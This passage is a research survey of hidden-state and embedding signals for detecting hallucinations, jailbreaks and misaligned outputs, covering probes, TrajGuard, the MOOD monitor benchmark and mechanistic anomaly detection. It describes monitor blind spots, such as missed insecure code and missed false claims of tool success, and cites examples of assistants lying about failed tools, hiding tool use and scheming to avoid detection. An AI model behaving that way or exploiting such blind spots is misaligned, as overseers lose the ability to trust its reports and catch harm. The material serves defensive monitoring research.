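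With the limit in place, the AUROC on test answers was 0.88 to 0.89 for four different observers. Asking the same observers whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave only 0.42 to 0.73, although a better-designed question might have narrowed the gap. Excluding all answers by one of the six models from training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, so the probe can probably check answers from a model that was not in its training data, at least if that model resembles the others.

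Changing the dataset was a bigger problem than changing the model. On HaluEval, another collection of hallucinations, the same probes had the following AUROCs:

- 0.84 to 0.94 for answers to questions
- 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue
- 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain that drop, but it does contain summaries, and there the probes had scored 0.77 to 0.84.

Grounding is also different from truth. An answer that repeats a document's mistake is grounded, and a true statement is ungrounded if the documents don't mention it.

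### False statements that look familiar

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, sorts hallucinations by where they fall in a space of text embeddings. These come from a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a whole text into one point, so the method does not use the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Encoders learn to place texts with related meanings close together. Marín distinguishes three cases:

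- An answer that ignores the supplied document stays closer to the question than to the document.
- An answer with invented content, such as a made-up institution, falls outside the region of plausible answers.
- An answer with a wrong detail in the right setting, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, falls among the right answers.

Under the taxonomy, geometry should detect the first two kinds but not the third. To test this on realistic mistakes, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. For a question about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person invented an answer about repairing folded proteins instead of cutting DNA. Mistakes like this use words from a neighbouring subject. In subjects where they were common, comparing each right answer with its invented counterpart identified the right one 88% of the time. Where answers follow a standard template, as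 in programming, the figure was 57%, barely better than guessing. All the invented answers came from one person, so other people's mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

Common misconceptions were even harder to detect. TruthfulQA pairs true answers with false ones that many people believe. Similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.37 for picking out the true answers, because the false ones tended to be closer to the question. A score based on the typical direction from questions to good answers did about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

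A popular false belief, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains, appears in many texts and in the same contexts as true statements. A language model has probably trained on it many times, so its hidden states may look ordinary and it may give the statement a high probability. Marín measured text embeddings, so applying the result to hidden states is an inference. If that inference is right, distance from a reference set would miss these errors. A supervised probe could still catch them, but only if the hidden states differ consistently between true statements and popular false ones.

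### How topic, length and format imitate an error signal

A score can appear to detect errors when it only detects the topic. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 trivia questions and 60 of 100 maths problems wrong. A score that flags every maths problem and no trivia questions has an AUROC of 0.77 over all 200 questions, although it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

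Real test sets have similar differences. In RAGTruth, the share of answers with unsupported content ranges from 18% to 64% depending on the task, and from 9% to 56% depending on which model wrote them. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.89 on the whole test set but 0.86 when they scored each task separately and averaged the results. Answer length also predicted unsupported content, with an AUROC of 0.66 on its own. But comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC by just 0.01, so most of its success must have come from something other than length.

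Writing style can have a larger effect. A classifier that Marín trained on text embeddings separated true from false TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious, while the false ones are short and blunt. The result therefore need not contradict the claim that geometry can't detect misconceptions. The same differences in style could have helped Armstrong and colleagues, who calculated a direction from fifty examples. It chose the right TruthfulQA answer 72% to 81% of the time when those examples came from TruthfulQA itself.

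HaluEval has a different flaw. Its false answers, which ChatGPT was instructed to write, are often easy to recognise. The similarity between question and answer alone, without the supporting documents, separated them from the right answers with an AUROC of 0.94. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues transferred best to HaluEval's questions, so part of that success may reflect an easy test.

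## Can geometric signals warn of unsafe outputs?

Geometric signals can find some unsafe outputs that a safety classifier misses, but they raise too many false alarms to be the only basis for blocking. Unsafe requests are usually rare, so most alarms will be false even with a fairly accurate detector. These signals are best used as a low-compute way to choose which conversations to review more closely.

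### Four different targets

Papers in this area often use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" loosely. A detector may be looking for any of four things:

- An unusual prompt is unlike the reference data. A polite question in Swahili is unusual for a monitor that has only seen English.
- A harmful request asks for something the model shouldn't provide, such as instructions for making a weapon.
- A jailbreak prompt is an attempt to defeat the model's refusals, usually so that it will answer a harmful request.
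- A harmful output is an answer that does harm or helps someone to do it.

A detector of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts does not necessarily detect harmful outputs. The model may refuse the request, or the jailbreak may fail. A harmful output can also follow an innocent prompt. For example, an assistant might tell a user that it has booked a table when the booking tool returned an error.

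### Signals in the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, studied how a model's uncertainty changes as it reads a prompt. Their measure is not a distance, but it comes from the same hidden states. At a chosen layer, they turn each token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, using the weights that the model normally applies only after its last layer. They then calculate the entropy:

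H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t.

For two of the three models, their best score is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and up for Gemma 7B. If the entropies at five successive tokens are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls at three of the four steps, so the score for Llama would be 0.75.

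The paper's positive examples are harmful requests from three collections. Nikolenko and colleagues call them jailbreaks but did not check whether the models answered them. The Llama model was also a base model, not trained to refuse requests, so a jailbreak would have had no refusal training to overcome.

About 69% of the way through the layers, the score separated these requests from ordinary prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests. The AUROC fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma, which means the harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

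The study concludes that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. It does not compare the signal with simple features such as length or vocabulary, which might separate the original collections just as well. It also sets no threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, label prompts as jailbreak or benign. They studied eight models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama and Mistral before and after instruction training. At each layer, the hidden states of N prompts with T tokens each and d activations per token form a three-dimensional array X. They approximate this array as a sum of R simple patterns:

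X[n, t, i] ≈ a₁[n]b₁[t]c₁[i] + … + a_R[n]b_R[t]c_R[i]

The number a_r[n] measures how strongly prompt n contains pattern r. A small classifier uses these numbers to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones. Training one classifier per layer shows in which layers the two differ most.

Kadali and Papalexakis then used the signal to try to block jailbreaks. If a new prompt looked like a jailbreak at certain layers, their system skipped those layers while the model answered. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, so that any protection would come from the skipping. The system blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. The other 6% is effectively a false-alarm rate, which is high for a system that mostly receives harmless prompts.

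### Signals in the answer

A jailbreak prompt can hide its purpose, but a successful attack must eventually produce harmful text. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks Mahalanobis distance while the model writes its answer.

Their reference data are 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. At each of eight layers, they fit one Gaussian to each group, after reducing the number of dimensions. Each new token then gets the score

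r = D²_benign − D²_malicious

A token with squared distances of 40 from the benign group and 55 from the malicious group scores −15, and a later token with distances of 60 and 45 scores 15. TrajGuard smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and averages them across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the answer and asks a judge whether the text so far is safe. By default, the judge is the same language model with a different prompt.

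TrajGuard is a classifier built from two distances, and it needs examples of malicious instructions. Its score does not measure how unfamiliar a hidden state is. A state with a squared distance of 500 from both groups scores 0, even though it is unlike anything in the reference data.

At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states often still overlapped with those of benign prompts. They drifted towards those of malicious prompts as the model generated its answer, almost immediately in Vicuna 7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B. A monitor that checks only the prompt would miss this drift.

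Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the results concern harmful outputs. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

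Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are separate safety classifiers. In this test they received only the prompt, while TrajGuard could also use the answer, so the comparison favours TrajGuard.

The geometric score alone raised the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points, but adding the judge cut that increase to 1.0 point. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no geometric score, also added 1.0 point but delayed each answer by 750 milliseconds instead of 190, so the score saved time without reducing false alarms. Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the judge stopped by itself, so it's unclear whether the score helped catch them.

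The geometric score also reacted to sensitive topics. TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per prompt on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on safe questions that sound dangerous.

### Failures missing from the training data

Misbehaviour is harder to detect when the monitor's developers did not foresee it. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, called MOOD (MAAD in an earlier version). Existing safety classifiers may have been trained on almost every known failure, so Feng and colleagues trained their own "guard models" on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset left out.

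The benchmark labels the assistant's behavior, so its harmful outputs include some that follow innocent prompts. In one example, a user asks the assistant to add an item to a to-do list, the software returns an error, and the assistant says it added the item.

A guard model estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's own hidden states at the last token of safe training conversations, then combined the two scores:

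S = S_guard + λ · S_distance

They made λ as large as they could without catching fewer unsafe conversations of the familiar kinds, so choosing it required no examples of the new failures. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Type of unsafe conversation | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
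|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but this average includes the familiar kinds in the first row. For the seven new kinds alone, it rose from 31% to 38%.

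By their measure, adding Mahalanobis distance improved all six guard models they tested by 2.6 to 7.6 points. For five of the six, it helped more than adding perplexity did. With both added, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model caught slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model did alone (36.7% against 36.0%).

The gain depended heavily on the choice of representation. With Gemma 2 9B, using the guard model's last token gave a gain of 6.0 points, while averaging over tokens, taking the maximum, or using a model without guard training gave only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the test conversations, so the 6.0 points may be somewhat optimistic, although the same choice also worked for the other five guard models.

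The improvement came with a serious false-alarm problem. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced this to 7.6% without changing the detection of unsafe conversations. Developers can therefore fix this kind of false alarm easily, but only after they notice it and check that the conversations are harmless.

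Distance was poor at detecting insecure code and lies about tools. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations caught only 1.8% of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that hidden states can lose distinctions that did not matter in training, much as the classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not separate dogs from cats.

Training on labelled examples of misbehaviour may work better than measuring distance. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained supervised probes on conversations that illustrate 18 signs of misaligned behaviour. On benchmarks outside the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as a strong language model acting as a judge. The two studies used different tests, so comparing their numbers doesn't show how much better the probes are than distance.

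### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces an output by an unusual process, even if the output looks normal. For instance, a model's answers might usually be consistent because they are true, but sometimes only because the model is trying to avoid suspicion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the approach in 2022. His original version involves finding an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted examples, then checking whether that explanation also applies to a new case. Practical versions use statistics instead of an explanation, and flag activations that differ from those on trusted examples.

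Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such versions in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. They trained most of their detectors only on easy questions with Alice-type names. They tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both types.

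The label therefore indicates which of the two modes the model was in. Neither mode is harmful, so the experiment uses a planted fault as a stand-in for hidden misbehaviour. The table shows AUROCs for four of the ten tasks. "Best" is the highest AUROC for any detector, picked after seeing the test results.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
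| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was often perfect on arithmetic, but on the other tasks it depended on the model. Llama did not learn the faulty rule properly on three tasks that the table omits, so there was nothing to detect there. It did learn the rule for populations and sentiment, but most detectors still did no better than chance on those two tasks.

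Even the successful detections may have relied partly on surface cues. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained Bob. Detection was usually easier in that version, which suggests that the detectors were partly responding to the names.

They also worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the faulty rule gave a wrong answer. This is appropriate for a method that detects unusual processing, but it means an alarm is weak evidence that the output is wrong.

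More elaborate detectors did not help much. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. Detectors that use the same activations seem to pick up the same differences.

The research group EleutherAI, which ran the project, called the Llama results "discouraging" in an undated update and gave the work a lower priority. Detection worked where the average hidden states for the two types of prompt were far apart, but they were closer together in Llama. A model's behaviour can evidently change in an important way without its hidden states moving far enough for these methods to detect the change.

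### A million requests

The value of an alarm depends on how common unsafe requests are. If a share π of requests is unsafe, and a detector flags a share s of the unsafe requests and a share f of the ordinary ones, the proportion of alarms that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are unsafe, and a detector flags 80% of the unsafe requests and 5% of the ordinary ones. It catches 80 unsafe requests but also flags 49,995 ordinary ones, so only 0.16% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

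A stricter threshold or a second check would raise the proportion. The table compares this detector with three hypothetical alternatives.

| Method | False alarms | Unsafe requests caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 49,995 | 80 | 0.16% |
| Stricter threshold, flagging 0.1% of ordinary and 40% of unsafe requests | 1,000 | 40 | 3.8% |
| Second check that removes 17 in 18 false alarms and no true ones | 2,778 | 80 | 2.8% |
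| Second check that removes 99% of false alarms and 10% of true ones | 500 | 72 | 12.6% |

The stricter threshold saves a lot of work but misses 60 of the 100 unsafe requests. Feng and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off. When they lowered the guard model's false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the share of unsafe conversations it caught fell from 44% to 39%. At a rate of 0.5%, it caught 34%.

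If a detector catches 80 unsafe requests in a million, it can flag only about one ordinary request in 12,500 for half its alarms to be right. None of these studies tested enough harmless conversations to measure a rate that low. For example, TrajGuard raised no extra false alarms on 200 ordinary instructions, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would produce 15,000 false alarms in a million requests.

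The table's first version of a second check resembles TrajGuard's judge, which reduced the added false alarms from 18.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The assumption that it never rejects a true alarm is optimistic. *AutoMonitor-Bench (2026)* tested 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour and found a consistent trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The second check's task is also harder than its score on random requests suggests, because the only ordinary requests it receives are those the first check flagged. If it relies on features similar to the first check's, it may repeat the first check's mistakes.

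The false-alarm rate can also change after deployment. If 2% of the million requests were harmless and written in Swahili, a monitor like the one Feng and colleagues tested would flag about 19,700 of them. With the 20 extra reference conversations, it would flag about 1,500.

Another option is to test requests in batches. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares the hidden states of a batch with those of a reference set that contains no attacks. This can reveal a pattern too weak to notice in a single request. But if the 100 unsafe requests were spread evenly, a batch of 10,000 would contain only one. Batch testing is more promising when attacks come in clusters, for example when one account sends many versions of the same request.

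### Harm from familiar states

The main objection to geometric warnings is that unfamiliarity and harm are different properties, so more data and better thresholds can't fully solve the problem. A model can produce harmful output from an entirely familiar state, and an unusual state is often harmless. Similarly, image classifiers can give right or wrong answers from both familiar and unfamiliar states.

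A false report that a tool worked is almost identical to the many true reports in the training data. It differs in that the tool returned an error, which may barely change the hidden state. Harm can also depend on facts outside the conversation. The same command to delete a folder is safe on a test machine and disastrous on one that holds the only copy of a company's records. If the text is identical in both cases, the hidden states are too, so no measurement of them can tell the cases apart.

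The usual argument for geometric signals is that they can be useful without identifying harm, because they can appear early, take little compute, and direct a slower, more careful check to the right place. TrajGuard's results support this argument. It usually raised the alarm within 18 to 33 tokens, before the model had written much of its answer. It added about 5 milliseconds per token on Vicuna 7B, compared with about 40 for the two separate safety classifiers. On ordinary instructions, it called the judge for the slower check about once in every 17 prompts.

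The case for using geometric signals alongside other monitors is strong, provided that an alarm leads to a review and not to automatic blocking. Geometric signals can weaken when a system is optimised against them.

Directing review in this way also misses any unsafe request that was not flagged. In the example of a million requests, the original threshold fails to flag 20 unsafe ones. Random checks of the unflagged requests could find some of them, but reviewers would have to read about 47,500 requests for each one they found.
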